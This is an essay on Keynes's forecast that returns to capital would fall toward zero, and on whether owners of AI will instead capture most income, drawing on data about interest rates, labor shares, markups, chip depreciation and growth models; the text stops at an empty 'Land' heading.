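# Keynes's "euthanasia of the rentier" and the future income of AI owners

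## What did Keynes predict, and what did the prediction depend on?

The "euthanasia of the rentier" is John Maynard Keynes's forecast about income from property. The British economist made it in the last chapter of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), a book written in the wake of the Great Depression and mostly about unemployment. He argued that capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other durable equipment that people make for use in production, could become so plentiful that merely owning it would earn almost nothing. Many economists who study advanced artificial intelligence now expect nearly the opposite, with machines replacing workers and most income going to the machines' owners.

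A rentier lives on income from owning assets rather than from work, enterprise or skill. Naito (2016) notes in *Relevance of the Euthanasia of the Rentier Concept* that Keynes meant bondholders when he first used the word, in a 1923 book. By 1936 he was also writing of the "functionless investor", a term that fits anyone whose only contribution is owning assets.

Keynes's forecast concerns the rate of return, which is what each £100 of capital earns in a year. The gross return is what remains after wages, materials and other running costs; the net return also subtracts the capital's loss of value from wear and obsolescence. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to owners, and the labor share is the fraction that goes to workers. Neither the return nor the capital share measures how ownership is distributed. The capital share depends on the net return and the size of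 the capital stock relative to income. If the stock is worth five years of income and earns 5 percent net, owners take 25 percent of income. If the return drops to 1 percent, they take 5 percent, or more if the stock has grown faster than income. So a lower return need not mean a lower share, although a return near zero almost certainly does.

### What the owner of a machine would lose

Suppose a machine costs £100 and needs £10 a year of repairs and new parts to stay as good as new. It brings in £20 a year after wages and materials. The figures below are invented but follow Keynes's categories.

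| Part of the owner's yearly income | Machines scarce | Machines abundant |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and obsolescence | £10 | £10 |
| Skill and supervision | £3 | £3 |
| Risk | £2 | £2 |
| Mere ownership | £5 | £0 |
| Gross return | £20 | £15 |
| Net return | £10 | £5 |

As more firms install the machine, competition lowers the price of its output until the £5 is gone. Keynes regarded that £5 as economic rent, income an owner receives only because an asset is scarce, above what is needed to bring it into use. An owner who runs the business well still earns the £3. A passive shareholder who pays a manager keeps only the £2 for risk, and perhaps not even that. In chapter 16 of *The General Theory*, Keynes thought that investors with no safe return left might chase doubtful ventures so eagerly that they lost money on average.

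People could still save for old age, but their savings would not grow. Keynes compared such savers to the poet Alexander Pope's father, who retired to Twickenham with a chest of guineas and paid his household bills from it.

### Why the return should fall

Keynes thought that when workers are idle, extra saving reduces investment as well as consumption. Someone who decides not to have dinner today takes business from the cook without ordering a dinner for next week, so the cook sees trade fall and has no reason to buy a bigger stove. Saving releases resources for building capital only at full employment, when the cooks and stove-makers are all busy. Keynes therefore thought the usual defense of large fortunes in his day, that the rich save and their savings build factories, was backwards whenever there was unemployment.

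What limits accumulation below full employment is the willingness to invest, and here Keynes needed a measure. His marginal efficiency of capital is the rate of return that a buyer expects on one more unit of newly built capital. Keynes defined it as the discount rate *m* that solves

cost of the new asset = Q₁/(1 + m) + Q₂/(1 + m)² + … + Qₙ/(1 + m)ⁿ

where each Q is the income that the buyer expects from the asset in that year, after running expenses. Firms go on investing as long as *m* is above the interest rate, and stop when the two meet. He borrowed an illustration from the older Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall. A hat-making trade that has to pay 20 percent interest will install only the machinery it can least do without. At 10 percent it installs more, at 6 percent more again, and at 3 percent it buys machines that add just £3 a year for each £100, after wear and tear.

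In Keynes's argument, the authorities push the interest rate down until firms want to invest enough to employ everybody. If they keep this up for decades, the stock of houses, factories and railways grows every year, and each addition earns less than the one before, mainly because the extra output lowers prices. The interest rate then has to fall again to keep everyone in work. The process ends when new capital earns little more than the cost of replacing it, plus pay for risk and skill.

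The capital is still as physically useful as before. The thousandth hat machine makes hats as well as the first did, and it earns its owner less only because there are 999 others. *The Triumph of the Rentier?*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, says Keynes sounds "distressingly neoclassical" here, since the claim that an abundant input earns a low return is ordinary textbook economics. He disagreed with the textbooks about why capital had stayed scarce for so long.

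Keynes argued that the interest rate on money limits investment in new assets. Nobody builds a house expecting to earn 3 percent if they could earn 4 percent by lending the money instead. The interest rate on money is slow to fall because, as Keynes explained in chapter 17 of *The General Theory*, private firms cannot hire workers to produce more money when people want to hold it, and nothing else can replace it.

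### Land and capital

Keynes compared interest with rent on land. Owners of capital and owners of land both collect an income because their asset is scarce. But workers can always build more machines but not more land in central London, so in Keynes's words, "there are no intrinsic reasons for the scarcity of capital".

The whole forecast depends on this contrast between capital and land. Land still earns rent however many machines there are. Falling interest rates even make the landlord richer on paper. A plot that brings in £100 a year forever is worth £2,000 when interest is 5 percent and £10,000 when it is 1 percent, and its price rises without limit as interest approaches zero. So the return on wealth cannot reach zero while people can buy a safe, permanent rent at a steady, finite price, unless a tax takes the rent.

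Keynes did not discuss this in chapter 24. He came closest in chapter 17, where he suggested that the desire to hold land had kept interest rates too high in some past societies, much as the desire to hold money did in his own time. The difficulty extends to any fixed factor, meaning an input whose supply cannot be increased through investment.

### The conditions

Keynes's boldest wording, in chapter 16 of *The General Theory*, is more guarded than its reputation suggests. He wrote "I should guess" that a "properly run community" could bring the marginal efficiency of capital "approximately to zero within a single generation". In chapter 24 the timescale is "one or two generations". Three years earlier, in his Yale Review essay *National Self-Sufficiency*, he had written that the society he wanted might require interest to fall "towards vanishing point within the next thirty years". These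 passages imply a date somewhere between the early 1960s and the 1990s, but in none of them was Keynes predicting what capitalism would do if left alone.

Keynes's guess depends on several conditions. The most important is that the demand for capital is "strictly limited", which he said he felt sure of. He argued in chapter 16 that a given workforce can usefully put only so much work into making equipment, because somebody has to operate it afterwards. For example, one weaver gains little from a hundredth loom. This argument depends on machines needing people, which would stop being true under full automation, when machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, so that labor no longer limits output.

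Keynes's prediction also depended on population not growing fast. Every additional worker needs a house and tools, so when population grows, part of each year's investment only keeps capital per person constant. Bibow (2026), in *Some Reflections on Climate Change in a Keynesian Spirit*, interprets Keynes as saying that population growth postpones abundance unless faster capital accumulation or better technology offsets it.

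The prediction also depended on lasting full employment, which Keynes did not trust markets to deliver. He thought lenders might not accept less than 2 or 2½ percent on long loans. If new capital earns less than that, firms stop building while households keep trying to save, and employment falls until the community is too poor to save anything. Keynes called this the fate of Midas and believed that Britain and the United States had already experienced some of it since the First World War.

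The prediction also depended on people continuing to save until capital was abundant. Keynes would not deny "the possibility, or even the probability" that low interest rates might make people so ready to spend that the economy reached full employment with hardly any extra accumulation of capital. In that case, how much the living should give up for their successors would be a separate decision.

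The Yale Review essay adds that if capital can move freely between countries, interest rates tend toward one worldwide level and no country can take its own rate to zero. Naito therefore lists a closed economy, or in practice capital controls, among the doctrine's requirements. The 1936 chapters mostly take this condition for granted.

Keynes's forecast depends on so many conditions that it is partly a political program. He wanted taxes on large incomes and inheritances, low interest rates, and a "somewhat comprehensive socialisation of investment". Under this last policy, the state would set the country's total investment and "the basic rate of reward to those who own" the equipment, while private firms would still decide what to make. He wanted these changes to come gradually, without a revolution.

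Could such an economy hold together at all? Aspromourgos, in *‘The Functionless Investor’*, built a small model to find out. Each unit of output uses up *v* units of capital and *l* units of labor, and if the profit rate is *r*, the real wage is

w/P = [1 − (1 + r)v] / l

With v = 0.5 and l = 1, a 10 percent profit rate gives a wage of 0.45, and a zero rate gives 0.50, which is all the output left after replacing used-up capital. In the model, the government fixes the interest on its bonds at zero and increases its spending at the same rate as the workforce grows. Taxes and the deficit adjust, shares still pay a premium over bonds, and full employment is sustainable. But a central bank committed to zero interest can't raise rates to fight inflation, so either another policy must control prices or the rate must occasionally rise above zero. The model also doesn't explain how a country would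 get from its current economy to this one.

### Does interest pay people to wait?

Many economists would say that the £5 in the machine example is not economic rent, because it pays somebody for waiting. Marshall held that most people prefer enjoyment now to enjoyment later, and that this preference keeps wealth from piling up and interest from falling. Mises Wire's *Keynes and the Euthanasia of the Rentier*, a polemic from the free-market Mises Institute, goes further, contending that interest would exist even for Robinson Crusoe, who has no money.

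The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had already supplied the algebra. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered a community that discounts future satisfaction at a yearly rate ρ. If *u* is the satisfaction from spending one more pound, the best plan for saving obeys

du/dt = −u(r − ρ)

As long as the return *r* is above ρ, people gain by consuming less now and more later, so capital grows. Saving stops when *r* falls to ρ. This makes ρ a hurdle rate, the net return that capital must exceed for people to keep adding to it. If ρ is 3 percent, the owner of the £100 machine permanently keeps £3 of the disputed £5.

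Keynes had two answers. In chapter 14 he argued that interest rewards people for not hoarding money, rather than for waiting. Someone who keeps banknotes in a drawer waits as long as someone who buys a bond, but earns nothing. This is a fair point about what lenders are paid for, but it doesn't settle what happens in the long run. If savers are unwilling to accumulate more at a return of 3 percent, accumulation stops there, whatever the payment is called.

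The better answer is in chapter 24, where Keynes conceded that private saving might stop before capital ceased to be scarce, but said that "communal saving through the agency of the State" could continue until it did. A government can save by spending less than it collects in taxes and investing the difference.

This works logically, but it has a consequence that Keynes did not mention. Once the return is below their hurdle rate, private savers stop saving and start selling their assets to fund spending, and the state has to take over what they sell. If nearly everyone's hurdle rate were 3 percent, the state would end up holding most of the capital, or the loans that finance it. That is hard to reconcile with Keynes's assurance, in the same chapter, that the state need not own the instruments of production. The problem is smaller if enough people, like Pope's father, will save for old age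 at no interest.

There is also a moral case for the state to be more patient than its citizens. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", a failure of imagination, and the economist Arthur Pigou had likewise treated it as a personal weakness with no place in a social plan, according to HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*. But this patience requires heavy saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300. Keynes wanted a pace that did not put a "disproportionate burden" on the living, which implies slower saving than Ramsey calculated and makes an estimate of a single generation look optimistic.

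Zero is also not always the right target for the return on capital. The economist Edmund Phelps showed in 1961 that the capital stock which allows the highest lasting level of consumption is the one at which *r*, the net return, equals *g*, the growth rate of the economy. Past that point, additional capital takes more output to maintain and extend than it yields. Naito quotes the French economist Thomas Piketty's explanation that when r = g, rentiers must reinvest their whole return to keep pace with everyone else, and have nothing left to live on. In the nearly stationary economy of chapter 16, *g* is about zero, so Keynes's target is right. In an economy growing at 2 percent, a government that pushed the return down to zero would make its citizens poorer.

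So Keynes's end state remains possible, though reaching it takes a determined government. The reply doesn't support his claim that the demand for capital is strictly limited. Public saving can add any number of machines, but the return falls only if each new machine is worth less than the last.

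## Did owners' income fade after 1936, and what do AI owners earn now?

Lenders still earned interest after the dates by which Keynes expected their income to fade, roughly the early 1960s to the 1990s. Bondholders lost a good deal to inflation in the 1940s and again in the 1970s, but in the early 1980s long-dated American government debt paid more than 5 percent a year above expected inflation. This real yield then began a long decline. In January 2000 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, at a real yield of about 4.3 percent. The yield on such bonds was below zero by the end of 2012 and reached about −1 percent in August 2021, so lenders could expect to get back less purchasing power than they lent.

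The bond market alone could suggest that Keynes was right but a generation late. *Keynes and the death of capitalism*, a 2019 post on the blog Coppola Comment, argues this on the grounds that capital had become too abundant and its real return had been falling for thirty years. The post adds that the people who suffered were middle-income retirees living on their savings, not the rich capitalists Keynes had in mind.

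The retirees' loss was real, but the return on capital mostly held up while interest rates fell. *The Rate of Return on Everything* (2019), by Òscar Jordà and colleagues, found that shares and housing each earned about 7 percent a year after inflation in 16 rich countries from 1870 to 2015. Part of that return is capital gains, which falling interest rates inflate, so profits are a better test. *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (2018), by Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio, compares profits on capital with interest rates in the United States. The first two rows below are averages from their data, and the last two are estimates from their model, all rounded.

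| United States | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate on safe debt | 2.8% | −0.3% |
| Gross profit as a percentage of capital | 14% | 15% |
| Markup of prices over costs | 8% | 15% |
| Extra return that shareholders require over safe debt | 3% | 5% |

Safe interest rates fell by about three percentage points, while the gross return on business capital rose slightly. The net return did a little worse than the gross return because firms had shifted toward computers and software, which lose value faster than buildings. But neither return collapsed as the bond yield did.

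The bond yield has since recovered. The 10-year U.S. real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, up 1.06 points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and 2.95 percent a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

### Why profits did not follow interest rates down

If firms could borrow for almost nothing and still earn 15 percent gross, why didn't they build until the return fell? Simcha Barkai's answer, in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), is that the extra income was never a return on machines in the first place. He estimated what US corporations outside finance would have needed to earn to cover the cost of their capital. The required return on a unit of capital is

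R = i − π + δ

where *i* is the cost of funds, *π* is the expected rise in the price of the capital goods and *δ* is the rate at which they wear out. Multiplying R by the capital stock gives the cost of capital. Whatever remains of a firm's output after wages and the cost of capital is pure profit.

Barkai found that pure profit's share of these companies' output rose by about 13 percentage points between 1984 and 2014. The share going to workers and the share needed to pay for capital both fell. In his model, both can fall at once only if firms charge higher markups because they face less competition.

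The weak point is *i*, for which Barkai's main calculation uses the yield on high-grade corporate bonds. When that yield falls, measured pure profit rises almost automatically. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman showed in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019) that the same method produces very large pure profits in the 1960s and 1970s, a sharp fall in the 1980s when interest rates were high, and then a recovery. Few economists believe that competition changed in that way. More likely, the bond yield is a poor measure of the return firms' investors required.

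Farhi and Gourio use share prices to deal with this. If shareholders had become as willing as bondholders to accept low returns, share prices should have risen enormously relative to dividends. They rose only moderately, so shareholders must have been requiring a larger premium for risk, by about two percentage points. Even after accounting for this, they estimate a sizable rise in markups. But their model has as many adjustable parameters as facts to match, so its good fit is no evidence that it is right.

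Intangible assets account for some of the rest. Suppose a firm earns £15 on £100 of recorded capital. If it also owns £50 of software and designs that its accountants never counted as capital, its return is closer to 10 percent than 15. Farhi and Gourio estimate a smaller rise in markups when they include such assets. Barkai thinks the missing capital would have to be implausibly large to explain his whole result.

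A larger risk premium doesn't contradict Keynes, because he expected owners to go on receiving pay for risk. Higher markups are a bigger problem for him, because building more machines removes the scarcity of machines but not a patent, a famous brand or a dominant position in a market. Barkai estimates that income from plain capital did shrink, much as Keynes hoped, but that another kind of scarcity income more than replaced it. A bondholder could therefore lose nearly everything Keynes said a rentier would lose while a shareholder in the same economy grew richer.

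### Workers' share of income

The latest official figure for the US labor share is 52.8 percent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers businesses outside farming and goes back to 1947. The bureau's next release, summarized in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), doesn't include a labor share, but it reports that labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. The labor share is that cost divided by the price of the output, so unless prices fell too, the share fell again.

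A broader measure gives a similar result. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure covers the whole economy and excludes self-employed people's earnings, so the 49.6 percent is not directly comparable with the 52.8 percent.

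Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income came too early for AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, put it at 63.9 percent in early 2000. So more than half of the 11-point drop since 2000 had happened a decade before ChatGPT. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed by Roytburg (2026) in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes the recent productivity gains to ten years of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. In his view, AI's contribution so far has been to concentrate profits further in a few firms.

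A smaller share also need not mean lower pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity

w = λ × (Y/L)

in which the wage *w* is the labor share λ times output per hour of work. If automation cuts λ from 60 to 54 percent but raises output per hour by a fifth, wages rise by 8 percent. They estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their model assumes competitive markets, however, and they note that if the share fell because firms extracted rents, wages would fall directly with nothing to offset it. That returns the matter to Barkai's question about markups, which the labor share alone can't answer.

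### Who profits from AI

Nvidia, which sells the chips, has so far made the largest profits from AI. It earned $65.3 billion on $115.8 billion of revenue in one quarter, or 56 cents per dollar of sales, Xinhua reported in November 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Its revenue covered less than half of what it spent to serve customers and develop its next models.

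How much of Nvidia's profit is economic rent in Keynes's sense depends on how long the profit lasts. Alfred Marshall used the term "quasi-rent" for income from something that is scarce only until producers can make more of it. For example, owners of fishing boats earn quasi-rent when demand for fish jumps, and lose it once shipyards have built enough new boats. A landlord's rent doesn't end this way, because producers can't make more land.

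Income is worth much less to an owner if it shrinks over time. At a 5 percent discount rate, $1 a year forever is worth 1/0.05, or $20. If the annual payment instead shrinks by 20 percent a year, the income is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.20), or $4. Two companies with identical profits this quarter can therefore differ fivefold in value to their owners.

Much of Nvidia's profit looks like quasi-rent, because data-center builders want more advanced chips than factories can make, and new factories take years to build. But supply is growing. Roytburg cites figures showing that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion through 2023. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, and Nvidia's 56 percent margin gives them good reason to continue.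 Nvidia's advantage in software is the most likely to last, because programmers have spent almost two decades writing code for its chips and moving that code to other chips is costly. This protects some of Nvidia's margin, but probably not a margin as high as 56 percent.

The threat is closer for companies that develop models. Anybody can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once such a model is good enough for a task, any firm with the hardware can offer it, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. A developer can then charge more only while its own model is better, and it has to keep paying for research to maintain that lead. This research accounts for part of OpenAI's loss. The loss may turn out to be an investment in a lasting position, as Amazon's early losses were, but OpenAI is losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, so it does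 not yet earn a rentier's income.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two outcomes in a November speech. As Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) summarized it, enough competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", while concentration would send the gains to the owners of a handful of firms. Barr thought competition had so far kept access fairly broad, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026).

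### Is AI a rentier's asset?

The sociologist Gerbrand Tholen expects the second outcome, at least in part of the industry. In *From human capital to asset ownership* (2026), he calls AI a "productive rentier asset", meaning that it changes how people work and also earns income because its owner controls who may use it. He accepts that applications are competitive, but they rely on cloud platforms, proprietary models and hardware that a few companies own and that customers find expensive to leave. He thinks the gains go to those companies through access charges and lock-in.

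In Tholen's account, workers lose bargaining power even if AI is cheap. A lawyer's bargaining power depends on how scarce the lawyer's knowledge is, and that scarcity disappears faster when there are more interchangeable models. This seems right, and it is compatible with AI companies earning very little. A price war among developers would hurt both developers and lawyers, while clients would benefit.

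Tholen, however, uses "rent" more loosely than Keynes did. He says his case does not depend on AI firms earning persistently unusual profits. He also cites a Marxist objection from Maher and Aquanno, who argue that rent should produce returns that stay above average and that even the leading technology firms do not earn such returns. Tholen can set this objection aside because his subject is what happens to graduates. It is decisive for Keynes's subject, though, because an owner whose return only covers wear, risk and skill has no scarcity income to lose.

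The history of earlier technologies suggests that AI owners' returns will be low. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus studied how much of the benefit from new technology American businesses kept between 1948 and 2001. He reasoned that when productivity rises, innovators' profit margins should widen if they keep the gains, and their prices should fall if they don't. He found that prices fell, and estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent of the gain at first. He also estimated that this extra profit eroded by about 20 percent a year, and that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gain over the whole life of an innovation, with nearly all the rest going to consumers.

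If AI produces enormous gains, even 2 percent of them would be an enormous sum for its owners. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy, so a few firms could have kept far more. His data end in 2001, before most of the rise in markups that Farhi and Gourio estimate and before the cloud platforms that Tholen has in mind. Daco says a handful of firms took the early gains from computing in the 1990s, before cheap software spread them to everyone else. He sees no guarantee that the gains from AI will spread on the same timetable.

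Nordhaus draws on half a century of measured prices, while Tholen offers a plausible mechanism but no profit figure. Model developers will therefore probably keep a small part of AI's value, except where rivals cannot enter the market.

### What the AI boom has done to interest rates

AI has so far been good for bondholders, the people Keynes first called rentiers. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted this in a 2024 Bloomberg column, also published by Advisor Perspectives as *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*. He forecast that real rates would rise for a considerable time, reversing a four-decade fall. Chips, data centers and power plants are expensive, and he thought human-level AI could raise investment by 5 percent or more of US GDP within a short period. He expected saving not to keep up, partly because aging societies spend their savings. He also expected AI to make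 capital more productive, so borrowers would pay more for it.

He was right about the direction. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) attributed most of that year's rise in US ten-year yields to higher real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

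It is less clear whether AI caused the rise in yields. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, examined US saving and investment and concluded that the evidence points "overwhelmingly" to the government's budget deficit. The relative amounts support his conclusion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. But the deficit was already about $1.8 trillion in 2025, while those companies sold only $108 billion of bonds in that whole year. Because the deficit barely changed, it does not easily explain a one-point rise in yields in twelve months, unless investors have changed their minds about how long it will last.

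The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the bond market and found that expected future short-term rates explain much of the rise in Treasury yields, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Either government or data-center spending could explain this, because a central bank has to keep rates higher when total spending is strong. Both probably contributed, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

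Higher interest rates also change what gets built. The economist Paul Krugman argued in October 2026 that AI investment is crowding out other investment, and Roytburg describes a housing industry struggling with expensive credit while data centers keep construction out of recession. Keynes's process depended on investment continuing until every kind of capital was plentiful. If data centers replace houses, computing gets cheaper while houses stay scarce, and landlords keep collecting the scarcity income that more building would have removed. Cowen expected the pressure on rates to ease once AI had made people rich enough to save more, but he thought that would take several decades.

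## Would returns still fall if machines could do all the work?

Keynes's thousandth hat machine earns little because it competes with 999 others for the same hatters and customers. How strongly the return falls as capital accumulates is a fundamental question of macroeconomics, according to the growth theorist Robert Solow (2015). Economists usually answer it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines, firms raise capital per worker by 2 percent.

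Below one, capital and labor are gross complements: when capital becomes plentiful, its return falls so fast that its share of income shrinks. Above one they are gross substitutes, and plentiful capital takes a larger share. The standard formula for output with a constant elasticity σ is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *a* is the weight on capital. In a competitive market a unit of capital earns what the last unit adds to output, so

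gross return = a(Y/K)^(1−ρ)

capital share = a(K/Y)^ρ

Suppose that *a* is 1/3, there is one unit of labor, and capital grows from 1 to 10.

| | Gross return | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K = 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | 0.7% | 5% | 1.36 |
| K = 10, elasticity 1 | 7% | 33% | 1.44 |
| K = 10, elasticity 2 | 18% | 61% | 1.15 |

The starting return is unrealistically high because the example begins with capital worth only one year of output, but the pattern doesn't depend on that starting point. An elasticity of 0.5 gives Keynes's case, in which owners have ten times as much capital but about a fifth of their former income, and the wage has doubled. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls by less than half and owners' total income rises more than fivefold. The return never drops below 11 percent, however much capital they add, because machines can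 produce output without workers.

An elasticity of one gives the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), in which the return falls just fast enough to keep capital's share constant.

### Estimates from machines that need operators

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the elasticity is above one, so accumulating capital raises its owners' share of income. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, replied that most published estimates are below one. Of the 31 he took from an earlier survey, 26 were below one, and the median of all 31 was 0.52.

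Rognlie also noticed that these estimates use gross returns, while Piketty's argument concerns net income. If capital earns 10 percent gross and loses 5 percent to depreciation, a one-tenth fall in the gross return, to 9 percent, cuts the net return by a fifth, from 5 percent to 4. With realistic American numbers, the net elasticity is about two-thirds of the gross one. Accumulation therefore raises owners' net share only if the gross elasticity is above roughly 1.5, and two of the 31 estimates were that high.

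A larger survey, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, gives a lower figure still. The 3,186 estimates it collected from 121 studies averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two weaknesses in common methods.

Piketty's main evidence was that capital and its share of income had risen together in recent decades. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounts for the whole long-run increase in capital's net share of income across the G7 countries since 1948. Housing income rose from about 3 to 9 percent of the total, while income from other private capital fell from 23 to 20 percent. He attributed much of the rise in housing income to scarcer land and more expensive construction. If he is right, owners gained because one kind of capital stayed scarce, which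 is compatible with Keynes's view that abundance lowers returns.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel add a simpler argument. If capital could already replace labor easily, machines could multiply without needing more workers, and each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth. But the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a very long time. Whatever the regressions show, this is hard to reconcile with an elasticity well above one.

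So Keynes was probably right about the capital he knew. But all of this evidence comes from machines that people had to operate, so it can't show what the elasticity would be for machines that operate themselves.

### When firms can buy the weaver too

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models that they revised in 2025, start with the extreme case of perfect substitutes:

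Y = AK + BL

Here *A* is what one unit of capital adds in a year to output or, if the output is more machines, how many machines one machine can build. The billionth machine adds as much as the first, so the gross return stays at *A* however much capital people accumulate. The wage stays at *B*, so workers are no poorer than before, but their share of output, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero as capital grows. If engineers improve the machines, *A* rises, and so does the return.

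One weaver gains little from a hundredth loom, but Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants, who add to the number of workers. Keynes's forecast of falling returns depended on slow population growth, whereas under full automation investment itself produces new workers.

In one of their models, firms can put capital into equipment, such as looms, or into robots that do what people do, such as weaving. Suppose a third of income goes to equipment. Once robots are worth building, firms spend £1 of every extra £3 on looms and £2 on robot weavers. The number of looms per weaver, human or robot, stops rising, so the return on looms stops falling. As long as somebody can build such robots at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even without a large breakthrough.

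Trammell and Patel reach the conclusion most opposed to Keynes's. They expect robots to stay useful as they multiply, interest rates to be many times higher than 5 percent, and owners' share of income to approach 100 percent. They add that people might still work and that wages might be high.

In a 2026 interview on Patel's podcast, Trammell accepted that full automation could raise or lower capital's share. If people quickly get enough of all machine-made goods, the price of those goods could fall faster than the quantity rises, and most spending would move to things that people want from other people, such as live ballet. Computing has behaved a little like this. The number of transistors has grown enormously, but the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to a finding by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited.

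Trammell still expects owners' share to rise, because new products keep arriving. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who predicts that once yurts, yogurt and horses are plentiful, people will spend all their money on singers. That prediction would have been wrong, because people found other things to buy. The interview's other guest, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, was less sure. He noted that people spent more on services after industrialization made goods cheap, and said nobody has good data on what customers would pay to keep a human involved.

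Demand for capital could therefore still be "strictly limited", as Keynes put it, under full automation, but the limit would have to come from what people want, because the number of available workers would no longer set one. The history of new products favors Trammell, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all of those products needed human labor somewhere in their supply chains.

### Wear and obsolescence

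Even if the return on capital never falls below some minimum, that minimum may be too low to keep people investing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) argues that capital grows without limit only if its gross return always exceeds depreciation plus the hurdle rate, because accumulation stops if the return falls below that sum.

The worked example with an elasticity of 2 shows how much depends on this. Suppose the hurdle rate is 4 percent.

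| | 10% depreciation | 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Gross return that savers need | 14% | 9% |
| Lowest gross return possible | 11% | 11% |
| Capital stops growing at | K ≈ 59 | never |
| Final net return | 4% | about 6% |
| Final capital share, gross | 79% | approaches 100% |

With 10 percent depreciation, the return is low, as Keynes predicted, but owners hold so much capital that they still take 79 percent of output. Part of that only replaces worn-out machines, so their share of net income is lower, at 52 percent, but still about double the 26 percent they started with.

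Albrecht thinks AI hardware will depreciate much faster than 10 percent a year. The rapid progress that makes machines better substitutes for people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If depreciation is 30 percent and savers require a 3 percent return, capital has to earn 33 percent before depreciation, no matter how much has already accumulated. He considers it quite possible that accumulation would stop with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 percent.

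The evidence from chips supports his 30 percent. The price of a given amount of data-center computing falls by about that much a year, according to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026). *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a project to run AI models on discarded hardware, tracked second-hand prices on eBay. By March 2026 Nvidia's A100 chip had lost 84 percent of its value since its release in May 2020, or about 27 percent a year. The older V100 had lost 99.4 percent since May 2018, or about 48 percent a year. The big technology companies spread the cost of such hardware over five or six years in their accounts, but Fortune (2026) reported an analysis that puts its economic life at about three.

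Rental prices look better for owners. Patel says that Nvidia's H100 now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites the rents on older chips as evidence against the investor Michael Burry, who accuses technology companies of understating depreciation. But Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that buying it was a good investment. High rents can also end with a shortage, as they did for Marshall's fishing-boat owners when the shipyards caught up.

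A problem with Albrecht's argument is that obsolescence, unlike wear, comes with cheaper replacements. Suppose a chip costs £100 and rents for £33 a year. If the same computing power costs £70 a year later and £49 the year after, but still rents for £33, new buyers earn 47 percent and then 67 percent gross. At that rate the return on new chips soon passes any fixed threshold. Fast obsolescence can stop accumulation only if the rent falls roughly as fast as the price, as it has historically. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could equally be a law that the value of computation halves every 18 months. So whether depreciation makes Keynes's forecast correct depends mostly on whether people run out of uses for computing.

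### Land

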